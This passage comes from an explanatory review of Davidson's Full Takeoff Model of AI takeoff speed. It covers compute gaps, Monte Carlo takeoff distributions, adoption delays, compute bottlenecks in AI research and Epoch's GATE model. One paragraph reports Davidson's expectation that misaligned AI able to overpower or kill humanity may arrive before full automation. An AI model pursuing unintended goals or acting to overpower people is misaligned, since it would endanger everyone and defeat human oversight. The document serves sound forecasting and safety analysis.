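(Davidson's table gives the last difference as 8 years, which doesn't match the dates in the table.) The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is easier to build than AI that can automate all cognitive work. The differences would be larger if both sets of dates were for the same milestone.

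Davidson attributes about 6 years of difference between his model and Bio Anchors to the help that AI gives before full automation, and another 2 to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. His model also includes some delays that Bio Anchors leaves out, so the net difference is smaller than 8 years in the first two rows.

The last two rows show the effect of a wider gap. Raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays the Bio Anchors date by 12 years but the Full Takeoff Model's date by only 6. Because the gap grows from 4 OOMs to 6, the compute needed to reach the 20% mark rises only tenfold, from 10³² to 10³³ FLOP. AI starts to help almost as early as before, then speeds up progress across the wider gap. Davidson concludes that if full automation doesn't arrive by 2060, the most likely explanation is a high requirement combined with a narrow gap.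 AI would then remain too weak to help much with research until shortly before it could do everything.

In the model, a wide gap gives people fewer years to prepare for full automation than a narrow gap does, but more of those years have AI that resembles the final systems closely enough to be worth studying. With a narrow gap, AI has little economic effect for most of the time before full automation.

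These results depend on holding the full-automation requirement fixed. That made sense for Davidson, who started from an estimate of the requirement and worked backwards to the 20% mark. Someone who could see AI approaching the 20% mark would know the starting point better than the end point. If we instead fix the 20% mark at 10³² FLOP in the example above, full automation comes 1.6 years after that mark with a gap of 2 OOMs and 4.8 years after it with a gap of 6, so a wider gap means both a longer takeoff and later full automation.

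Davidson includes a version of this reasoning in his strongest case for a slow takeoff. He suggests that we could use evidence for a wide gap to argue that the requirement must be high, instead of using the requirement to limit the gap. Anyone convinced by that evidence should expect full automation later than the model's central date, even though widening the gap in the simulation makes that date earlier.

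## How likely is each takeoff length, given uncertainty and what the model omits?

The aggressive and conservative settings gave takeoffs of 0.4 and 27 years because each put every input at the same end of its range. If seven inputs varied independently, all seven would land in the fastest quarter of their ranges about once in 16,000 tries (4⁷ = 16,384). Usually, some inputs would speed up takeoff while others slowed it down.

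Davidson estimated how likely each length is with a *Monte Carlo analysis*, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times. The median simulated takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

### How the draws work

For most inputs, half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, intervals that span the same ratio are equally likely. The returns to software research, for example, range from 0.8 to 5 with a best guess of 1.25. A draw between 1.25 and 2.5 is as likely as one between 2.5 and 5, because both intervals cover a doubling. Before any further adjustment, about a quarter of the draws are above 2.5 and a quarter are below 1, where software progress can't keep accelerating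 without more chips.

Davidson correlated inputs that he expected to move together. The strongest correlation is between the growth rates of different kinds of investment. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably will too. A high full-automation requirement tends to go with a wide compute gap, because whatever makes full automation require so much training compute may not apply to the easiest 20% of tasks. A low requirement tends to go with fast investment growth, because spending starts from a lower base.

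Correlated growth rates make extreme takeoffs more common, since fast growth in one area less often offsets slow growth in another. Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong. On the other hand, the true value of an input might lie outside his range, and the draws allow for that only with the full-automation requirement.

Under the redrawing rule mentioned earlier, the program drew new values for everything except the requirement if a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Davidson kept the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that transformative AI didn't seem close, so redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

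### The distribution of takeoff lengths

The table gives takeoff lengths in years. The "lower requirement" columns come from a second analysis, in which the median full-automation requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

| Percentile | All tasks, standard | All tasks, lower requirement | Research tasks, standard | Research tasks, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
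| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28.0 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 24.2 |

(In one place Davidson gives the standard 90th percentile as 11 years, but his table and *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for the model, both have 12.5.)

The aggressive setting's takeoff of 0.4 years falls between the 1st and 10th percentiles of this distribution, and the conservative setting's 27 years falls just below the 99th. But a draw can produce a takeoff that short or that long without every input at its extreme, because the draws vary the full-automation requirement, which the settings fix at 10³⁶ FLOP. With a high requirement and best-guess values for everything else, takeoff lasted 15.7 years.

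Lowering the median requirement by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) shortens the median takeoff by about 40%, largely because the redrawing rule limits the gap to about 4.3 OOMs at a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP. Half the draws in the second analysis have a requirement at or below that level, so wide gaps are rare. A low requirement also leaves more room to increase the largest run's share of the world's chips.

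The 20% starting point is arbitrary, but other measures of takeoff give similar results. *Monte Carlo analysis* includes two of them:

| Measure | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to automate 20% to 100% of tasks | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| AI multiplying cognitive output by 2 to by 10 | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| World output growing 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 12.2 years |

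The *Takeoff speeds report* uses 5% growth as a sign that something very unusual is happening and 20% as a pace people would struggle to keep up with. The close match between the first and last rows depends on the model's assumption that AI is put to work immediately. If adoption took years, the measures could differ a lot.

### Why the median is shorter than the best-guess run

Takeoff lasts 5 years in the best-guess setting but 2.9 years in the median draw. One of the two reasons Davidson gives is that the redrawing rule removes many of the wide gaps, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about 4 years. This is close to the 4.1 years we get by shortening the best-guess takeoff in proportion to the gap (5 × 3.3 ÷ 4).

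The draws also include cases in which research tasks are much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In these cases, AI already does most hardware and software research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks. Research is therefore moving quickly when takeoff starts, and the median takeoff length falls to about 3 years.

The average takeoff in the draws is 5.1 years, almost the same as in the best-guess run. A minority of very long takeoffs pulls the average well above the median, so the same results can fairly be summarized as "about three years" (the median) or "about five years" (the average).

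The median takeoff of 2.9 years comes from measuring the takeoff in each run and then taking the median. Subtracting the median dates, 2038 for the 20% mark and 2043 for full automation, also gives a misleading answer of 5 years, because the median run for one date usually isn't the median run for the other.

### What the percentages leave out

The takeoff lengths come only from the 89% of runs that reach full automation before 2100. The omitted runs probably have longer takeoffs than average, since they tend to have high requirements and slow progress. Leaving them out therefore probably understates the chance of a long takeoff. If every omitted takeoff were longer than every counted one, the median would rise only to about 3.5 years, but the 80th percentile would rise from 7.6 to about 12.5 years.

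The 10,000 runs also draw different inputs but all use the same equations, so if the equations have the wrong form, every run shares the mistake. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to test how well it predicted the next ten years, but acknowledged that this would be a weak test because Davidson had probably fitted some of the inputs to those years.

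The history of games is one reason to doubt the short takeoffs. AI Impacts found that computers took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson treats this as part of the strongest case for a slow takeoff, because it's odd to expect AI to cross the human range in most paid work in under ten years when single games took longer. He has several possible explanations:

- The gap may be wider than he thinks, which would also mean a higher full-automation requirement.
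- Investment in game-playing programs grew slowly, and AI didn't help with the research.
- Much of the progress in games came from hand-written programs, which may improve more slowly than machine learning.
- The range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range of people who earn money from a game.

He doesn't know which of these is right and calls the question very important for further work. The last explanation seems strong because the model covers only paid tasks.

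### Delays in putting AI to use

In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it. Real organisations take longer to adopt AI, which could make takeoff longer or shorter, depending on whether we measure it by what AI can do or by what AI actually does.

If AI that could help design chips and algorithms isn't used, research goes more slowly and full automation comes later. We can estimate the effect with the simple model in which the compute gap is a line from 1 to 0. Suppose crossing it takes 12 years without automation and 6 years with the minimum gain from automation. If each year's research benefits only from the previous year's AI, the crossing takes about 7.6 years instead of 6, a little over a quarter longer. Davidson expects delays to be fairly short in AI research and chip production, which don't involve the public.

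The wider economy can instead change faster than AI capabilities do. Suppose AI could do 20% of tasks in 2035 and 100% in 2040. Companies take three years to adopt the weaker AI, but only six months to adopt the stronger one because it can do most of the work of integrating itself. The economic change then happens between 2038 and the middle of 2040, taking two and a half years, although the capabilities took five years to develop.

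Davidson partly allows for this with a narrower compute gap, since AI that organisations would need more than a year to adopt doesn't count towards the 20% mark. But that limit is based on how long adoption would take if organisations made it a priority, rather than how long it actually takes. If they adopt weak AI slowly and strong AI quickly, the effects will still be concentrated towards the end.

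Davidson expects much less time than the model predicts between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI able to kill everyone. He thinks the dangerous AI could even come first. He also expects AI that could give clear warnings of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, to arrive after the 20% mark, and he thinks AI able to overpower humanity would probably arrive before the 100% mark. If he is right, people would have less time to react than even the capability figures suggest.

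### The reviewer's objection about delays

The reviewer's doubts about using a narrower gap to stand in for delays are easiest to understand with an example.

Suppose software efficiency doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. Now suppose researchers need one month to put each improvement to use before starting on the next. Ten doublings then take about 34 months, and each later one takes at least another month, so progress is still extremely fast but its speed is limited. A narrower gap would only reduce the number of doublings before full automation, and would not impose that limit.

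Progress can therefore keep accelerating without limit only if the delay shrinks towards zero. The reviewer found this plausible as AI approaches full automation, but wanted Davidson either to state the assumption and argue for it or to add delays to the model.

Davidson's published summary still leaves delays out of the simulation. He answers part of the objection by arguing that delays in AI research will be short and that better AI may shorten delays elsewhere, then lengthens takeoff somewhat in his own forecast. This is a reasonable way to adjust the total length, but it doesn't correct the simulated path, which is least trustworthy in its final year because delays matter more when progress is faster. In the median results, a one-month delay hardly matters five years before full automation, when software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years, but it matters a great deal one year before,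 when efficiency doubles about every ten weeks.

### Workers who don't move straight away

The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over immediately move to other tasks. In the earlier example with 100 workers and ten tasks, automating five tasks freed 50 people to work on the rest. If those 50 people can't find new work, each remaining task still has ten people instead of 20. Output then rises fourfold instead of eightfold with unlimited AI on the automated tasks, and doesn't rise if AI only matches the people it replaced.

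If workers move to new work more slowly, takeoff takes longer because fewer people are available to improve AI. Davidson thinks this effect is important if AI takes over whole jobs, but less so if it takes over parts of jobs and people carry on with the rest. He cites Brynjolfsson (2018), who found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning but few consist entirely of them. In AI research, a programmer who no longer writes routine code can spend that time designing experiments. A lorry driver whose whole job disappears will find it much harder to move to new work, but that does little to slow progress in AI.

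The fixed curve linking compute to tasks doesn't account for how automating one task can standardise the work around it and so make neighbouring tasks easier to automate. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, this effect makes both very short and very long takeoffs less likely. In a very short takeoff, AI would have to do the hardest tasks before organisations had automated anything nearby. In a very long one, years of partial automation would make the remaining tasks easier to automate.

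### Data and training environments

The takeoff model doesn't include as inputs training data or the environments where reinforcement learning systems try things and get feedback. Under Chinchilla scaling, increasing physical training compute by 4 OOMs requires 100 times as much data. Better algorithms would cover part of a 4-OOM gap, so the actual increase in data could be much smaller, but Davidson notes that the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years.

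Training data may run short. Publishers can block AI companies from copying their work, courts can restrict the use of copyrighted material, and AI-written text can lower the quality of the data developers collect from the web. In medicine or law, practitioners may refuse to have their work recorded.

However, data could also become plentiful quickly. A computer can generate endless programming problems and test the answers, and AI could build new training environments as it gets better at programming. Davidson therefore says takeoff could be slower or faster than in the model, depending on how easy it is to get more data. He suggests measuring a combined gap that developers could cross with more compute or better data. In his forecast, he counts gathering data as one of the chores that lengthen takeoff. That seems right for tasks where feedback takes months, but it's less clear for mathematics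 and programming, where checking an answer is easy.

More compute and data may also not be enough, and Davidson's case for a slow takeoff includes the need for new kinds of algorithms. If AI could do 20% of tasks but then needed a breakthrough in reasoning about unfamiliar situations, the wait would add directly to the length of takeoff, whereas needing the same breakthrough to reach 20% would delay takeoff without making it longer.

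The same distinction applies to a war that cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips. A two-year interruption before the 20% mark would postpone full automation but need not lengthen takeoff. The same interruption during takeoff would lengthen it, though probably by less than two years, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on the chips they had.

### Investors' incentives

The model raises spending at preset rates and doesn't calculate whether a larger training run would be profitable. Davidson calls this approach "hacky". Investors' incentives could change takeoff length, and models that let investors choose how much to spend come later.

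AI companies might collect little of the value they create. If competition keeps prices low, customers get most of the benefit, and investors may refuse to fund ever larger training runs. If spending on the largest run stopped growing at the 20% mark while research budgets kept rising, better chips and algorithms alone would take about 12 years to cross a 4-OOM gap, compared with 7.5 years when spending grows as expected. These figures come from the simple calculation, which leaves out AI automation.

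Investors or governments could also spend faster than Davidson assumes. His strongest case for a fast takeoff includes huge economic and military incentives, and spending that is low enough to rise by 1 or 2 OOMs very quickly. If the gap is 2 OOMs, that rise could close most or all of it. Leaving out incentives therefore probably makes the simulated range too narrow, without biasing the model in one clear direction.

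Weaker economic gains would matter less, because most of AI's effect on takeoff length comes through research. Companies might replace people with AI that does a worse job but costs less, so that automation raises output by less than the model predicts. If output grew at 5% a year instead of 7%, spending on the largest training run would grow 2 percentage points more slowly. This would make little difference, because the run's effective compute is growing at about 154% a year at wake-up.

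### Sudden jumps in capability

The model assumes that AI improves smoothly as compute and research increase. Takeoff can still be short if the gap is narrow, but AI in the model cannot cross a wide gap suddenly. Including sudden jumps in capability would therefore make takeoff faster.

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this worse AI would already change the world. *Takeoff speeds report* accepts this as an argument for continuous progress but not for a slow takeoff, because the slightly worse AI might arrive a year earlier or only a second earlier.

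A smooth measure of algorithmic progress can miss how much a new algorithm improves performance at levels that were previously out of reach. The report gives an example from chess, comparing the 1998 program Fritz with the 2021 program Stockfish. Stockfish needs 100 to 500 times less computation (2 to 3 OOMs) to play as well as Fritz, depending on the level. But Fritz would have needed over 10 OOMs more computation to play as well as Stockfish at its best. Programmers made this progress over 23 years, so it isn't evidence of one sudden jump, but it does suggest that a new algorithm could add far more capability than a steady growth rate in efficiency implies.

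Davidson gives jumps less weight than the reviewer did. He finds the specific arguments for them unconvincing, but gives about a 6% probability to a substantial jump around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate happening at once. At 0.5 OOMs a year, ten years of progress is 5 OOMs, which is more than enough to cross his best-guess gap.

### Davidson's adjusted probabilities

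Davidson adjusted the simulated results by eye to allow for these omissions, and described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". These are the results in years:

| Percentile | Simulation, all tasks | Davidson, all tasks | Davidson, research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |

He also gives a 3% chance that takeoff for all tasks lasts less than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. That is shorter than 99% of the simulated takeoffs.

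He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI could jump across even a wide gap. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in using AI for AI research, the time workers need to move, and tasks such as gathering data.

The two changes nearly cancel out at the median. Suppose that 10% of takeoffs involve a jump and last less than a year, while the other 90% follow the simulated distribution but take 30% longer. The median is then about 3.2 years, the 80th percentile about 9 years and the 90th about 15. Davidson's median and 80th percentile are close to these figures, but his 90th percentile is 20 years, so he gives more weight to very long takeoffs than his two stated changes require. That seems sensible, because the simulation leaves out runs that don't finish by 2100.

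By rough interpolation, the chance of a takeoff under a year rises from about 15% in the simulation to 25% in Davidson's own forecast, and the chance of one over ten years rises from about 15% to 20%. His median is three years, but he thinks it almost as likely as not that takeoff will last either less than a year or more than ten.

His figures allow for ordinary testing and gradual release. They don't allow for companies or governments making an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months, because of catastrophic risks.

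## How far do scarce compute and unautomated tasks hold back AI research?

AI automation shortens takeoff in the best-guess setting from 14.0 years to 5.0. To save that much time, AI has to speed up research even though computing power for experiments is limited and some research tasks still need people. New discoveries also can't get harder to find too quickly. Davidson had little direct evidence on these points in 2023, but economists have since started to collect some from AI companies.

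### What AI companies buy when compute gets cheaper

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour and experimental compute can replace each other, measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company minimising its research costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it's below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at 0 the company needs the two in fixed proportions.

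Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job adverts and salary websites, and compute prices from GPU rental rates. There was no comparable data on experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. With a separate constant for each company, they fitted:

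ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour look easy to substitute.

But the best models keep growing, so testing an idea on something close to the best model takes more compute every year. In a second version, researchers therefore need experiments instead of raw compute:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

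Here x allows for learning from smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. This version adds training compute to the regression, and the estimated σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would add nothing unless they also got more frontier experiments.

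The two versions disagree because the first uses the price of compute, which fell, and the second uses the cost of frontier experiments, which rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. With a falling price, that implies they were using compute to replace other inputs, so the first version finds that the inputs are substitutes. The second version finds complements, because companies that spent a larger share on something even as it became more expensive must have found it hard to do without.

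Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the result. The second has a more serious flaw. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier experiments never changes, and a company that needed staff and experiments in fixed proportions would have had no reason to hire. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

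The first result isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which is below 1 instead of above it, though within the margin of error. On its own, the first version favours the aggressive setting and the second favours the conservative one, but I wouldn't move far from a prior view because of either.

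### A speed limit for research

We can convert σ into the Full Takeoff Model's ρ:

ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ corresponds to a σ of 0.67. The comparison is rough because his figure describes how well different tasks substitute for each other, not labour and compute specifically. He was more optimistic about laboratory equipment. He guessed that hardware research could speed up a hundredfold without more equipment, which implies a ρ of about −0.26.

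Epoch AI has used evidence from manufacturing to argue that compute would soon limit progress. Economists estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories, which gives a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, Epoch AI argued, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) turns this into a speed limit of 0.5^(1/ρ), the same formula as before but with compute fixed instead of capital.

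Full automation would add a lot of labour, but not an unlimited amount. In its model of software progress, Forethought assumes that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. The table applies the CES formula to that increase, with equal weights and no penalty for parallel work:

| Source of the value | σ | ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed limit |
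|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | 300 times | None |
| Forethought's software model | 1 | 0 | 30 times | None |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with adjusted prices | 0.89 | −0.12 | 15 times | About 330 times |
| Low end of Davidson's 2025 range | 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| Manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
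| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 0 | −∞ | No change | No change |

Davidson considers studies of factories a poor guide to AI research. They often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude (OOMs). Studies over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. AI researchers could also do things that have no real equivalent in a factory, such as testing ideas on smaller models and stopping unpromising experiments early.

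After discussing these possibilities with people in the field, he found a speed limit below 10 implausible and settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

But Davidson's speed limits assume that labour and compute have equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute has the other two-thirds of the weight, the limit at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, which is below what Davidson finds plausible. So either ρ is closer to 0 than −0.2, or progress has a lower speed limit than he thinks. The manufacturing figure is close to the best-guess setting, while Davidson's newer range favours a faster takeoff.

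### When better algorithms stretch the same chips

A CES function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. It leaves out how today's discoveries change what the same chips can do tomorrow. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, and it can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Suppose A is algorithmic efficiency and F is the CES function:

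research effort = F(A × compute for experiments, A × compute for AI researchers)

Doubling both inputs doubles the output of F, so effort grows in proportion to A, whatever the value of ρ. Progress then accelerates if this extra effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, by contrast, better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If labour and compute are complements in that model, software can't grow explosively unless a constant number of human researchers could have caused the explosion by themselves.

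Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments only if experiments at earlier model sizes remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests they can run. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. I find this only partly convincing, because research staff also grew quickly over those years, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

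There is also some evidence that large experiments matter. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research from his team at the University of Chicago. The algorithmic improvements that Josephson's team found to help most at scale were the ones that took the most compute to find and validate. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They illustrate an extreme case, where T is training compute:

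capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 doesn't change capability, but raising both to 1,000 increases it to a million. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms.

This evidence counts against a software-only acceleration and supports slower settings. It is a weaker objection to the Full Takeoff Model, in which the supply of chips grows throughout takeoff.

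### Could software accelerate on its own?

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts when AI takes over all AI research and then holds compute constant. As before, progress accelerates only while the returns to software research, r, stay above 1:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel research labour doubles.

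| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

Davidson and Houlden guessed that training the first such AI would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. They therefore allowed 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement for software to match human learning efficiency. They added another 4 to 10 because people see too little data to make full use of their brains, much of that data is irrelevant, and evolution may have missed better ways to learn. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

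One estimate gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, with half the progress coming from better software and half from more compute.

The median r of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden doubled that estimate because better training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware, and to 1.2 because discoveries will be harder to find by 2030. Modest changes to any of these steps would put r below 1.

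The reduction for experimental compute is the easiest to dispute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, uses continuous annual growth rates of 130% for compute, 85% for labour and 110% for algorithmic efficiency. With weights of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, research inputs grow at 115% a year and the overall return is just under 1. If compute then stops growing, only labour's third contributes, so the effective return falls to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and rising compute hasn't made those more plentiful.

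If we put the median inputs into their equations, r drops below 1 after just under 2 OOMs of improvement. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent speed, peaks at about 9 times and then slows down. The first year still brings 6.5 years of software progress, or just over three years of total progress. Most of this comes from the initial speed-up, so whether r is slightly above or below 1 matters less for a first-year forecast than one might expect. But the initial speed-up depends heavily on compute. With a ρ of −0.5, it would be less than 4 times even before any penalty for parallel work.

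Forethought's 1.2 is more optimistic than the Full Takeoff Model's 1.25, despite being slightly lower, because it already includes the parallel penalty and the slowdown from fixed compute. It supports a setting somewhat faster than the best guess. Ho and Whitfill's result is below even the conservative value of 0.8.

### Work that AI can't do yet

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI helps research. AI can become more efficient, doing more work per unit of compute, or more capable, reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out experimental compute.

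By Davidson's formula for the maximum gain from automation, with a ρ of −0.5 and a fifth of research tasks left to people, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 125-fold. More efficient AI can't raise that ceiling, but AI capable enough to cut the human share to a tenth would raise it to 1,000-fold.

AI may also improve some parts of an algorithm much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until the other process also becomes more efficient. They call this a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the design of new architectures.

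METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run on one task. But it suggests that these agents couldn't yet replace human researchers just by working for longer, which favours the conservative setting if later agents have the same problem.

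### How close is the feedback to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop with data from AI companies. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

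They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that it rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Multiplying these two numbers by the research productivity gain per point therefore gives more than 1 only if each additional point raises productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

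For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude, though they think it is very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained from February 2025, this is about 9% a point (ln 4 ÷ 16). The feedback would then have a strength of 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point, for a strength of 0.28. To pass the threshold, staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

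The threshold is uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold only 7% a point, so a fourfold gain would be enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18% a point. Nobody outside the companies has good data on recent training runs or on how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour. The paper concludes that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and it doesn't rule out the feedback becoming self-sustaining soon.

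Feedback below the threshold still amplifies improvements. If its strength stays at 0.56, a boost that would otherwise raise algorithmic efficiency by 1% eventually raises it by about 2.3% (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)), because each improvement helps to produce the next. The calculation also leaves out the extra chips that companies buy as AI earns them more money. The Full Takeoff Model includes that spending and doesn't depend on software accelerating without it.

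The return of 1 is between the conservative value of 0.8 and the best guess of 1.25, so it slightly favours a slower takeoff than the best-guess setting predicts. The 9% figure is weaker evidence about which setting is right, because all three predict weak feedback while people still do most of the research. Productivity gains that stayed below 15% a point even after AI had taken over most research tasks would be stronger evidence, and would favour the conservative setting.

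## Do other task-based models reach the same answer?

Three later task-based models cover much of the same ground as the Full Takeoff Model, but only one calculates how fast automation happens. The other two take that speed as an input and calculate its effect on growth, wages or jobs, so their fast cases can't confirm or contradict Davidson's takeoff lengths of five months, five years and 27 years.

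### GATE's curve from compute to tasks

The model that does work out the speed is Epoch AI's, which *GATE* (2025) describes. The name is short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", where "endogenous" means that investment is a result of the model instead of an input. It has three modules:

1. **AI development** turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute, and divides that compute between training AI and running it.
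2. **AI automation** turns the largest training run into a share of tasks that AI can do, and the compute for running AI into a number of "digital workers".
3. **Macroeconomics** combines people, digital workers and capital into output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

The second module uses a simpler curve than Davidson's. At the start of 2025, AI can do 10% of tasks. That share stays the same until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by an equal amount with every further order of magnitude (OOM):

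share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (OOMs past the threshold ÷ OOMs from the threshold to full automation)

By default, full automation requires about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run at the start is 10.8 OOMs smaller, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is 55% of that distance below the requirement, at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. On this curve, AI reaches the 20% mark at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson's compute gap, from the 20% mark to full automation, is therefore 5.3 OOMs, compared with his best guess of 4. At 0.8 OOMs a year, the average speed of his best-guess run, the gap would take between six and seven years to cross.

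Davidson had to redraw his random inputs when a wide gap clashed with a low requirement. The clash can't happen in Epoch AI's model, because the gap is a fixed fraction of the distance still to go. Changing the requirement changes the gap automatically:

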